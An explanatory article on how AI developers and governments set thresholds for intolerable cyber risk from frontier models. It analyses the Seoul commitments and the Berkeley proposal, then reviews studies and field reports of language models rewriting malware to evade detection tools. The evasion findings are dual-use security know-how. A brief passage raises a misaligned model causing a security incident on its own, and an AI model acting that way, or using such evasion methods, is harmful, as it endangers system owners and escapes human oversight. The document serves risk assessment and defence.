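# Setting thresholds for intolerable cyber risk from frontier AI models

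## What a cyber-risk threshold is

A cyber-risk threshold is the point at which an AI developer or a government has decided in advance that a model's usefulness to people attacking computer systems becomes unacceptable. It comes with a rule that a developer whose model reaches that point must add protections, restrict who can use the model, or withhold it. Such thresholds apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models read and write software well enough to find weaknesses in it, which helps both the software's owner and intruders. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities or risks trigger which protections.

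The practical reason to set a threshold in advance is that a company with a finished model, a large training bill and competitors close behind is poorly placed to decide how much risk is too much.

### The Seoul commitments

A few companies had published frameworks since September 2023, but setting thresholds became a shared commitment on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit's hosts, the UK and South Korea, had got sixteen companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them.

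*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, commits companies to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A dangerous ability does not by itself put a model over the threshold, because the company may still reduce the risk with safeguards such as refusals, automated filters, monitoring, and limits on access. The threshold applies to the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. The companies undertook to continue development and deployment only if they judged that residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

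They also promised to monitor how close a model was to a threshold, to explain how they had chosen the threshold, to give specific examples of intolerable situations, and to take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. The text lets a company base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model, or a combination of these, provided it is possible to assess whether a model has breached it. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024).

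The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks, but not all of them did. By December 2025, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve companies had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development. Every policy except Naver's listed cyberattacks or malware as a danger. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

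### Some security vocabulary

Company thresholds rely on a few terms from computer security, and whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on small differences between those terms.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use against a system. Vulnerabilities come from faulty security controls, insecure features and users' mistakes, and the longer one goes unfixed, the more exposed the system becomes, according to the UK Government Security Group's *Implementing a vulnerability management process*. An exploit is a working means of using a vulnerability to break in. Many flaws are hard to turn into reliable exploits, so a model that only finds flaws is less dangerous than one that also produces exploits for them. A patch is an update that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists.

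Attackers exploit zero-days, but they also do a great deal of damage through old flaws. Most of the fifteen vulnerabilities that attackers routinely exploited in 2023 started out as zero-days, compared with less than half the year before, according to an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in CIR Magazine's *NCSC cyber warning over zero-day vulnerabilities*. NCSC New Zealand's *Whakataunga 5 Judgement 5* reports that late patching contributed to a significant proportion of the agency's high-impact incidents over five years, and that attackers were still targeting a flaw from 2018. A hardened target is a system with up-to-date patches and good security practice. Many real systems fall short of that, so a model that fails against hardened targets may still be useful to criminals.

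Security specialists describe how attackers work in terms of tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines these from general to specific. A tactic is the broadest description of what an attacker is doing, such as gaining access to a company's network. A technique is a way of doing it, such as sending a deceptive email. A procedure is the detailed way a particular group carries out that technique.

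Most intrusions pass through four stages, which Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks* lists as survey, delivery, breach and affect. The attacker learns about the target, gets into a position to exploit a weakness, exploits it to gain access, and then pursues their goal, such as stealing data or stopping a service. Attackers are much harder to detect once they have full access. An end-to-end attack goes through every stage, and a model that can carry one out alone removes the need for a skilled person at each stage.

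### Capabilities, harms and safeguards

A capability threshold specifies something the model can do, such as finding and exploiting zero-days in well-protected software without human help. A harm threshold specifies an amount of damage, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. California's law on frontier models, for example, uses more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A carefully defined harm threshold also includes a probability, since almost any tool has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. For example, the limit might be a one percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack.

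Safeguards are separate from both kinds of threshold. They are the measures a developer takes when a model reaches a threshold, and the developer can change them without changing the model's underlying abilities.

Most companies use capability thresholds for cyber risk. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) explains why. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Thresholds based on the likelihood or severity of damage measure what people care about, but nobody can estimate either reliably. Thresholds based on compute, the amount of calculation used in training, are easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because they track risk better than compute does and developers can test whether a model has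 reached them, though with difficulty. The report also describes outcome-based thresholds, which are based on how far a model would advance a specific attack scenario.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that capabilities are sources of risk and should not be mistaken for the risk itself, which also depends on who the attackers are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. A test score shows that a model has an ability, but not how often someone will use it or how much that will cost.

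Suppose a hypothetical model, Larch, regularly finds zero-days in well-protected software and writes exploits for them in its developer's tests. The developer is considering two ways of releasing it.

Under open release, the developer publishes Larch's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, and 200,000 people download them. Suppose one in 2,000 of these people, or 100 in total, wants to break into other people's systems. Suppose also that each attacker has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a billion dollars of damage with Larch's help, and would have had almost no chance without it. The chance that at least one succeeds within the year is then about 63 percent.

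Under restricted access, the developer keeps the weights and lets 400 people at security firms use Larch on its own servers. Vetting should lower the proportion of bad actors among them, but even if the proportion stays the same, the expected number of attackers is 0.2 and the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is about 0.2 percent.

Larch has the same abilities in both cases, so it crosses the capability threshold in both, but only the open release crosses the one-percentage-point harm threshold. Companies are wary of harm thresholds because the result depends almost entirely on a guess, in this case each attacker's chance of success. If that chance were a hundred times smaller, the open release would fall just below the threshold.

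After a restricted release, the developer can also monitor the 400 users and cut any of them off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it offline, where the developer can't monitor them, according to the International AI Safety Report as cited in ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats for Cyber, IG, and eDiscovery*. However, restricted access works only as long as nobody steals the weights. The Frontier Model Forum adds that applicants can fabricate credentials, that legitimate firms have disloyal employees, and that strict vetting may deny small organisations a tool they could have used to defend themselves.

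Larch's danger also depends on what attackers already have. Security researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model increases what an attacker can achieve over a baseline, which is what the attacker could do without the model. If an equally capable model were already free to download, publishing Larch would add much less risk than estimated above. The baseline changes as other developers release models, and no single company controls it.

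Participants in the Oxford *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) did not agree on what measures companies should take when a model breaches a threshold, but they widely agreed that training compute should not be the only test of whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

### Why the line is hard to draw in cyber

Cyber attack and defence draw on the same skill, because a flaw has to be found before it can be exploited or fixed. A model that can find zero-days is therefore dangerous, but it is also one of the best tools available for eliminating them. A threshold that simply forbids this ability would deny it to defenders as well as attackers. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum expects developers to weigh the benefit to defenders when they manage these risks, though it gives no method for doing so.

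The same difficulty affects safeguards. A request to examine a program for weaknesses may look identical whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from a thief. The Forum acknowledges that malicious intent is very difficult to detect in these requests, and that filtering them often requires information about who is asking and which system they have in mind. Filters based only on the text will tend to block honest security work or let some attacks through, and reducing one error increases the other. This is a good part of why vetting users is appealing, whatever its flaws.

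A threshold that refers to "advanced" attacks or "hardened" targets can change in meaning while its wording stays the same. Researchers keep discovering vulnerabilities and vendors keep patching them, so an exploit that works against nearly everyone in March may work only against those who haven't installed the patch by June. Defenders also adopt new tools, and the Forum expects some abilities that look advanced today to become ordinary defensive practice. In June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly reported in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

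Despite all this, the companies' frameworks increasingly focus on whether a model can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an end-to-end attack with no human involved. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as an emerging consensus in the cybersecurity community. That seems overstated, since its report is based on discussions among its own member firms, but those firms' policies have converged, which makes them easier to compare.

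There is less agreement on what individual terms mean. Companies write of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement in interpreting those words. There is limited consensus on what counts as security "best practice", so two companies could both honestly report testing against hardened targets even if one company's targets were much better protected. No one has established how much evidence is needed to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum advises combining several kinds of test, because a single one is unlikely to be decisive. Even a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model can attempt a whole intrusion, may contain no defenders trying to stop it.

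Which attackers to worry about is also an open question. Uplift could matter because it turns thousands of novices into mediocre attackers who together overwhelm defences, or because it lets one group cause enormous harm, and a threshold that catches one of these dangers may miss the other. Frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers. The Forum itself says they generally pass over highly skilled and well-funded groups, which may be capable of the greatest harm, although the top tier of Microsoft's framework does mention experts with ample resources. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a threshold that does not depend on the attacker being a novice. A model crosses it if it can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or if it changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop.

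## The 2025 Berkeley proposal

Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote their recommendations to influence the frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. They held a roundtable and released a draft in November 2024, took comments at an online workshop in December, and published the full version in February 2025. The draft covered only dangerous abilities that people could misuse. The full version covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons of mass destruction to job losses. For each, a table gives the reasons for including it, some evidence, and one or more thresholds.

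The row on cyber operations has three thresholds:

- A model crosses the skill threshold if it has "sufficient expertise and ingenuity" to help create attacks that are novel, highly sophisticated, or both.
- It crosses the pace threshold if its knowledge, its use of tools and its ease of access change attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures, "outpacing cyberdefense development".
- It crosses the new-target threshold if it makes operations more efficient or more effective against "previously unaffected targets", and so significantly changes the threat landscape.

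The authors cite as evidence Check Point's account of criminals starting to use ChatGPT, work by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 on disguising malicious code with language models, a study of AI services sold in underground markets, Microsoft's report on advanced hacking groups that used AI for technical help, and a British government warning about ransomware. As they describe it, most of this evidence concerns help with established kinds of crime, and none of it shows a model devising a new kind of attack. The skill threshold therefore rests partly on expectations about what later models would do.

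The authors also worry that a misaligned or malfunctioning model could cause a major security incident by itself. Their thresholds mostly assume a human attacker, so they don't fit this case well.

### Expertise and ingenuity

A model supplies expertise when it lets a beginner do what a competent professional can already do, which increases the number of people who can carry out known kinds of attack. Ingenuity is the ability to devise something that no professional has done, and it adds kinds of attack that defenders haven't prepared for.

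The proposal defines neither word, but its case study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons borrows a similar distinction from an OpenAI study. That distinction is between giving someone better access to information about known threats and helping them develop new or more harmful ones. The cyber row includes both ideas in one sentence, and it isn't obvious what happens when only one of them applies to a model.

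Two hypothetical models, Alder and Rowan, have different strengths. Alder can reliably carry out a great many published techniques for a few dollars, but it never does anything an experienced attacker wouldn't recognise. Rowan has found an approach that nobody else has thought of, but describes it only roughly, so only an expert could turn it into a working attack, and that would take weeks.

The threshold requires "expertise and ingenuity", which makes more sense if it means enough expertise to help with sophisticated attacks or enough ingenuity to help with novel ones. The literal reading, which requires both, can't be quite right, because the same sentence covers attacks that are highly sophisticated without being novel, and a skilled team can run those using only known techniques. Alder has expertise without ingenuity, so on the literal reading it stays below the threshold no matter how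 many people it helps. On the other reading, it crosses the skill threshold if the techniques it has mastered include the most demanding ones. If it has mastered only simple techniques, it stays below on either reading, even if ten thousand thieves use it.

Rowan is an easier case. It probably crosses the threshold because it supplies the one thing the expert was missing. It can't finish the job, but the threshold only requires a model to assist. Very few people in the world could use Rowan, and they are likely to be the skilled, well-funded groups that company frameworks tend to leave out.

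The skill threshold covers unusually clever or difficult attacks, and the volume of attacks doesn't count towards it. If simple, repetitive crime is the bigger danger, the other two thresholds have to cover it.

Expertise is also much easier to measure than ingenuity. In an uplift study, some participants work on an attack-planning task with only the internet, others also have the model, and experts grade the results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues would regard a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success, or the rated accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points. The same would apply if it took non-experts halfway to expert level, provided this was a gain of at least 10 points. They give no numerical thresholds for cyber, which is not among their three case studies.

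Those numbers would apply fairly well to Alder. If beginners score 20 out of 100 on their own and 50 with Alder's help, and experts score 80, Alder has added 30 points and closed half the gap. But the numbers would miss Rowan, because the scale is based on what experts can already do. A model that moves an expert from 80 to 85 by supplying an idea nobody else had would look almost harmless. To recognise ingenuity, an evaluator has to know the field well enough to judge whether an idea is new. Even then, the evaluator could be wrong, because intelligence agencies don't publish their methods.

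### Thresholds about the world

The skill threshold describes a model, so a developer can at least try to test for it before anyone outside the company has access. The pace threshold is met only if attackers change their behaviour and defenders fall behind, and the new-target threshold only if new victims appear. A developer can predict these outside events but can confirm them only once they have started.

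A model crosses the pace threshold only if it changes attackers' methods and defence falls behind as a result. Suppose attackers begin using a model to write deceptive emails, and within a month the email providers' filters catch nearly all of them. The model hasn't crossed the threshold, because defence has kept up. It also wouldn't cross if defence fell behind because of budget cuts. Somebody therefore has to show that the model is the cause, which will be hard when attackers use several models and have no reason to reveal which ones.

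The answer also depends on who has access to the model, as it did with Larch, and on which defenders count. "Cyberdefense development" could mean inventing new defences or getting ordinary organisations to adopt them, and adoption can come long after invention. A hospital might take six months to install a patch that a software company published within a day.

The new-target threshold is mostly a matter of economics. Most stages of an attack used to require skilled people, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, and replacing them with AI could lead to far more attacks. Suppose breaking into a small dental practice takes $20,000 of skilled labour, and the practice would pay at most $5,000 to get its records back. The attack would lose money. If Alder reduces the cost to $500, the attack is worth trying even if only one attempt in five succeeds, since the average return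 is $1,000. The same is true of thousands of similar practices, so a model could reach an intolerable level of risk without any ingenuity.

However, a model could cause a great deal of extra harm without clearly crossing any of the three thresholds. If Alder doubled the number of criminal attacks on hospitals, the new-target threshold wouldn't apply, because criminals already attack hospitals. The pace threshold might not apply either, if attackers were using the same methods more often. Automating an attack nearly always changes the attacker's detailed procedures but hardly ever changes their broad tactics, and the proposal doesn't specify at which level a change in methods counts.

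A more basic difficulty is timing. Raman and colleagues insist that policies should prevent intolerable harm, not just respond to it, but two of their three cyber thresholds, read literally, can be applied only after the harm has occurred. A developer could treat these two as forecasts and judge whether a release would probably change attackers' methods or expose new victims. It could also use them as alarms after release, but this works only if it can still restrict the model. For an open-weight model, the release decision has to rest on forecasts and the skill threshold.

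Dropping the two outward-looking thresholds would still be a mistake. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. Of the three thresholds, only the skill threshold has this weakness. The other two measure something closer to the actual harm, but a laboratory test can't show whether they have been crossed.

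### How cautious the thresholds should be

The proposal called for thresholds that were "good, not perfect". Research on severe harms from AI is scarce, and a company that waits for a precise threshold has none in the meantime. The proposal recommended setting thresholds that err on the side of safety and revising them as evidence came in.

They also wanted a margin of safety, so they suggested setting the threshold where a model's contribution becomes "substantial", before it becomes "severe". For models whose weights the developer plans to publish, the threshold might be halfway to the level of a human expert. They wanted this margin partly because tests can miss what a model is able to do, and partly because they considered virtually all the safeguards of the time unreliable. Users could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or remove them with further training. The researchers concluded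 that some thresholds shouldn't take safeguards into account at all, which is stricter than the residual-risk test in the Seoul commitments.

Developers can add to the margin by comparing the top of a confidence interval, rather than the average, with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 25 points, and a study puts a model's uplift at 18 points with a confidence interval from 9 to 27. The average is below the threshold, but the top of the interval is above it. Under the proposal, developers may use either figure, but they should test a larger sample when the interval overlaps the threshold. Otherwise, a company could clear a dangerous model by running a study too small to show whether its uplift exceeds the threshold.

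A cautious threshold shouldn't be so low that any measurable effect crosses it. A large enough study can detect a trivial improvement, and if every detectable improvement counted as intolerable, developers would have good reason to run insensitive tests. The proposal's example of a detectable but tolerable effect is a 10 percent increase in a single dimension, such as the accuracy of an attack plan. Under the proposal, developers would respond to such a result by testing more thoroughly and strengthening safeguards before the effect became substantial.

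The choice of baseline matters because small increases add up. If five releases in a row each add 8 points of uplift over the one before, no single release looks substantial, but together they add 40 points. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and say developers should compare a new model not only with existing models but also with what people can do without AI, for instance by searching the web. A developer may be right that one more model adds little to what is already free to download, but if every developer reasons this way, nobody is responsible for the total increase.

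Finally, some thresholds may only trigger stronger risk management, rather than stop a company from developing or releasing the model. This makes low thresholds easier to defend, since a false alarm might lead to extra testing or a slower release rather than the loss of the whole model. The authors didn't specify which response belongs to which cyber threshold, though, and a few months later they emphasised refusal. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argued that if a model approaches an intolerable-risk threshold, the company's plans "need to include saying no". The two positions are compatible, but the earlier one gives more support to a company that wants to continue.

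### Why the cyber line can come later

The authors suggest that it may be right to draw a firm line earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for cyber, where they favour a more adaptive approach. They reason that a software company can often write a patch and send it to millions of machines within days, whereas new physical defences against a pathogen or a toxic chemical are usually harder, slower and more expensive to build. They think developers should deal first with the risks that have the fewest workable defences. They also expect AI to help defenders sooner in cybersecurity than in biology.

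This argument about repair is reasonable, but it leaves out how easy it is to attack. A biological attack requires access to a laboratory and a radiological weapon requires radioactive material, whereas a cyberattack requires only a laptop, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes. The Berkeley proposal itself relies on this kind of obstacle when it says that a beginner's access to knowledge about such weapons might be tolerable if the beginner had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Cyber has no equivalent obstacle, so a model that supplies the missing knowledge may supply nearly everything an attacker needs.

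Patching also works only against some attacks. It can't stop an employee from believing a fraudulent message or undo damage to a power grid. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for flaws in widely used software that updates itself, and weakest for old industrial equipment that its owners rarely update. Even for self-updating software, the case holds only while defenders can patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, which is roughly what the pace threshold is meant to monitor. The authors acknowledge predictions that more complex models will favour attackers, and if those are right, the extra time available for cyber risks will run out.

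### Words without a measure

The most serious objection to the cyber row is that nobody can tell when a model has crossed its threshold. The row leaves evaluators to decide how much expertise is "sufficient", and it does not specify how to measure either of the speeds that "outpacing" compares.

This fails the proposal's own standard, which is that thresholds should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Newman and colleagues likewise describe intolerable-risk thresholds as marking "a measurable point". *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly says that experts should be able to agree on whether a model exceeds a threshold, and that developers should set the threshold while designing the evaluation rather than debate it once they have results. Two honest experts could easily disagree about Alder, and a company that wanted to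 release it could choose the literal reading after seeing its scores. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) credits the Berkeley report with specific recommendations but still concludes that a government-led project would need better-specified thresholds than the existing ones.

Raman and colleagues anticipated this. They present the table as a set of starting points, to which developers and regulators should later add likelihoods and an explicit risk tolerance (how much risk is acceptable). They illustrate the form with other kinds of risk, such as a threshold for AI research that might be a model that speeds up machine learning by one percentage and raises the likelihood of losing control by another, with both figures left blank. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had already discussed thresholds that state both the likelihood and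 the severity of a harm. Raman and colleagues take from it the point that a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. If a developer has studied only two of the ten ways its model might cause harm, it can't let those two account for all the risk it is willing to accept.

The cyber row could take this form. For "outpacing", researchers could compare how long attackers take to adopt a new method with how long most organisations take to defend against it. If defence takes 20 days and a model cuts the attackers' time from 30 days to 3, defenders go from 10 days ahead to 17 days behind. For "sufficient", a developer could borrow the 25-point rule, at least for expertise. The proposal includes neither measure, but its wording rules out neither.

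Likelihoods are harder to estimate. The authors admit that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range. They cite a study of accidental releases from biology laboratories that estimated one would cause a pandemic every 560 to 13,000 years, a 23-fold range, and other researchers disputed even that. With the same spread, a developer might estimate that its model adds between 0.2 and 4.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. If the most it will tolerate is one point, that estimate can't show whether the model exceeds the limit. Ordinary intrusions are common enough for researchers to collect better data on them, but most attacks that would count as intolerable haven't happened yet.

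The reply justifies publishing rough thresholds in early 2025, when the alternative for many companies was no threshold at all, but it doesn't make those thresholds usable for a release decision. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same authors, seems to reflect a similar view, since it says that thresholds should be quantitative.

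Better data would not settle how much risk to accept. Raman and colleagues want regulators to decide that, and developers to then show that their models stay within the limit. They cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Regulators may disagree with one another, however. Raman and colleagues point out that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poorer one, and the same model may be on sale in both.

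## Malware altered to evade analysis tools

The Berkeley thresholds rest partly on evidence that code-writing models can change malware so that analysis tools stop detecting it. A change that hides malware from one kind of tool may not hide it from another.

### How tools recognise malware

The oldest way to detect malware is to compare each new file with a library of signatures, which are patterns that analysts have found in known malware, such as a distinctive run of bytes. This is fast and causes few false alarms, but it fails once an attacker changes the part of the file that the signature matches.

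Other tools use machine learning. Developers train a model on many malicious and harmless files, and it learns which features tend to distinguish them. The model can flag a file that no analyst has seen before, but it may rely on some superficial features, and changing those can mislead it.

Both methods are usually static, meaning that the tool examines a file without running it. Dynamic detection runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and monitors its behavior, such as the processes it starts and the connections it makes. Hybrid tools combine static and dynamic detection, according to *LLMalMorph* (2025), a study of AI-altered malware.

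Ransomware has to encrypt its victim's files however its author writes the code. Rewriting the code can therefore change everything a static tool examines without changing the behaviour that a monitor records. To evade the monitor, the attacker has to hide or change what the program does without making the attack fail, which is usually harder. Behaviour monitors also make errors, partly because backup software and other legitimate programs do some of the same things.

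### The study behind the Berkeley claim

For this evidence, Raman and colleagues cite Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2024), by Lucas Hu and six co-authors. Unit 42 is the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The researchers tested whether a language model could rewrite existing malicious code to evade detectors without changing what the code did. They chose rewriting because models at the time were poor at producing malware from scratch. They used a few hundred malicious samples of JavaScript, the language that runs inside web pages, and their main target was the company's own machine-learning detector. After the rewriting, the detector's classification changed from malicious to harmless 88 percent of the time.

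They also uploaded rewritten code to VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through many companies' scanners. They report that detection fell significantly, but give figures for only one script, taken from a page that steals passwords. Thirteen vendors flagged the original script, and none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later.

The 88 percent figure also has limits. Hu and colleagues could see their detector's scores as they altered the code, which an outside attacker normally couldn't. They also discarded any version whose behaviour had changed, so a tool that judged the remaining scripts by behaviour would have had the same evidence as it had for the originals.

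The Berkeley table leaves out the second half of the study, in which the researchers used the rewritten code for defence. They added 10,000 rewritten samples of malware from 2021 or earlier to the detector's training data. The retrained detector caught 10 percent more of the real malicious scripts from 2022 onwards. The proposal's summary, that models had changed malware so that analysis tools don't detect it, is accurate for the tools in the study, but a reader could easily take it to cover defences the study never tested.

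### Later measurements

*LLMalMorph* provides more complete evidence because it tested compiled Windows programs and checked how many altered versions still worked. It produced 618 variants of ten malware programs whose source code was already public, then submitted them to VirusTotal and Hybrid Analysis, two similar services whose scanners rely mainly on signatures and static analysis.

About 73 percent of the variants had a lower detection rate on VirusTotal than the program they came from. For the simplest program, the average share of scanners detecting malware fell from 72 to 41 percent. For several others it fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and for some it hardly changed. Most scanners still recognised most of the variants.

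Many of the variants that were better at evading the scanners no longer worked. The researchers counted a variant as working if it made nearly the same sequence of requests to the operating system as the original. By this measure, 86 percent of the less-detected variants of one program still worked, but only about 20 percent of the less-detected variants of Conti, a ransomware program, did. If the researchers had measured only evasion, they would have counted the other 80 percent or so of these Conti variants as successes.

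The study also compared the AI-made variants with those from an older tool that doesn't use a language model. Of the four programs tested, the AI-made variants had a lower average detection rate for three, by about 4 points on VirusTotal, and a slightly higher rate for the fourth. The researchers call the improvements "marginal". The comparison is also rough, because the older tool made only one variant of each program and was designed to fool a machine-learning classifier, not commercial scanners.

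Neither study tested a full set of defences. An experiment by Huang and colleagues, which *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) summarises, came closer. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated, to make 160 malware variants, and tested them on six antivirus products that scanned files and monitored behaviour. Results varied a lot between products, and some variants evaded most of the six. Ransomware was more likely to be detected by its behaviour, while the products did worst against fileless malware, which runs in memory without leaving an ordinary file to scan. Behaviour monitoring therefore helps but does not guarantee detection. *Obfusc8* studied 25 well-known scripts for PowerShell, a Windows administration tool, and also found that AI-altered versions could evade more than one kind of detection, including signatures and heuristics (general rules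 about what looks suspicious).

### What a fall in detection proves

A detection rate on VirusTotal is the share of scanners that flag a file, which is different from the chance that an attack succeeds. If 70 scanners examine a file and the rate falls from 80 to 70 percent, seven of them no longer flag it. Only organisations that use one of those seven have lost a layer of protection.

Most well-defended organisations have more than one layer of defence. Suppose a hospital has a file scanner that misses 20 percent of attempts with the original malware and 60 percent with an altered version, and a behaviour monitor that misses 5 percent of either. If the two fail independently, 1 percent of the original attempts get through and 3 percent of the altered ones. The hospital still stops 97 percent of the altered attempts, compared with 40 percent if it had only the scanner. But three times as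 many attacks succeed as with the original malware, so the scanner's failure matters even with a second layer.

The result is even weaker evidence of uplift. Programs that automatically disguise code existed before language models, and Hu and colleagues mention a free one with more than 180,000 downloads a week. They argue that defenders can easily recognise the output of such tools, whereas a language model's rewriting looks more natural. This is plausible, but they measured only how random the resulting text was, not how often scanners caught it. Their 88 percent figure therefore comes from comparing altered code with unaltered code, although an attacker without a language model would realistically use another tool to alter the code.

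The models used in these experiments also make the results harder to use for setting a frontier threshold. *LLMalMorph* used a fairly small open-weight model on a single graphics card. Such a model is already part of the baseline, so an evaluator would have to show that a new frontier model is much better at altering malware to evade analysis tools.

### Malware in the field

Laboratory studies can't show whether criminals use AI to alter malware so that it evades analysis. In November 2025, Google described malware that calls a language model while running. One example, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's Gemini to rewrite the malware's source code and saved the new version. It could do this every hour, according to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*. Google's analysts called this a new phase of AI abuse but said they were only starting to see such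 activity.

Later reports describe more use of AI for this purpose but add little evidence that it works. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at developing malware. In May, GTIG listed four malware families that used language models for disguise. Intruders linked to Russia had used two of them, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained AI-written decoy code, and comments in CANFAIL labelled the parts that did nothing, which helped analysts identify the trick. GTIG described such uses as often experimental and gave no detection rates.

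The May report also covered PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that used Gemini to interpret what was on a phone's screen and choose what to press. The model helped operate the malware rather than disguise it. Relying on a hosted model is a weakness for the attacker because the provider can cut off access. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY. Malware that used an open-weight model on the attacker's own server wouldn't have this weakness. By November 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group was concentrating on attackers' growing use of autonomous teams of AI agents, a bigger change than disguised code.

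*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), from the same company as the 2024 study, provides the most direct evidence on whether defences have held. It examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had turned up on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks' main endpoint product, and all 12 set off alerts. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product as bait. McBroom concluded that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs, and that existing tools catch it in the usual ways.

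This is consistent with the 88 percent, since the earlier study tested attacks on one static detector and the later one looked at several layers working together. For example, one of the 12 samples posed as a recipe application and carried a valid code-signing certificate, which at first kept static detection from flagging it. Behavioural analysis and a sandbox then identified it, and McBroom reports that it never ran successfully on a protected machine, although it reached more than 50 organisations.

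The figure of 12 out of 405 has several limitations. A security vendor was assessing its own products, and its data from customers' computers ended in June 2025, more than a year before publication. The sample could include only malware that somebody had already identified. McBroom also searched for exact copies of files, so the search could miss versions of the same program that differed by a single byte. This is a serious gap when the question is whether AI helps attackers produce many versions.

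Two other assessments are consistent with McBroom's. Unit 42 had seen no "meaningful shift in capabilities" from AI-enabled attacks, only attackers applying AI to methods they already used, though it thought AI did make them more efficient. *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends*, a report by another threat intelligence company, Recorded Future, found that attackers distributing malware in the first half of 2026 kept using familiar techniques to disguise and run it.

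### Cheap variation

Altered malware can be a serious threat even if no single variant is new. If defenders have to find a sample, analyse it and distribute a signature, and attackers can replace the sample within minutes, the signatures will always be late. In *LLMalMorph*, someone with relevant expertise spent less than 14 hours fixing errors across all 618 variants, or about 80 seconds each. McBroom found seven builds of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe an AI partly wrote. Its developer had compiled them within six days, a pace that McBroom thought suggested AI assistance. Palo Alto Networks' tools caught all seven, but a defender who relied on exact signatures might have needed a separate one for each build.

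Organisations that keep their behavioural rules and detectors current may not need to respond to each variant separately. One behavioural rule can cover a thousand versions of a program that all do the same thing, and a retrained detector can cover many more. But many small businesses have only basic antivirus software. Easily produced variants may do most of their damage to these businesses, rather than to the hardened targets that company frameworks tend to emphasise.

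### Which threshold the evidence concerns

The evidence is relevant mainly to the Berkeley pace threshold, because it shows that AI can make it easier to produce malware variants and that some attackers have started to use it this way. It doesn't show that defence is falling behind as a result, and the limited field data suggest that layered defences had kept up with the samples they encountered.

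This evidence has little bearing on the skill threshold, because a disguised copy of old malware is neither a novel attack nor, by itself, a highly sophisticated one. It could matter for the new-target threshold if cheaper evasion made it profitable to attack organisations that criminals had previously ignored, but none of these studies examined who the victims were.

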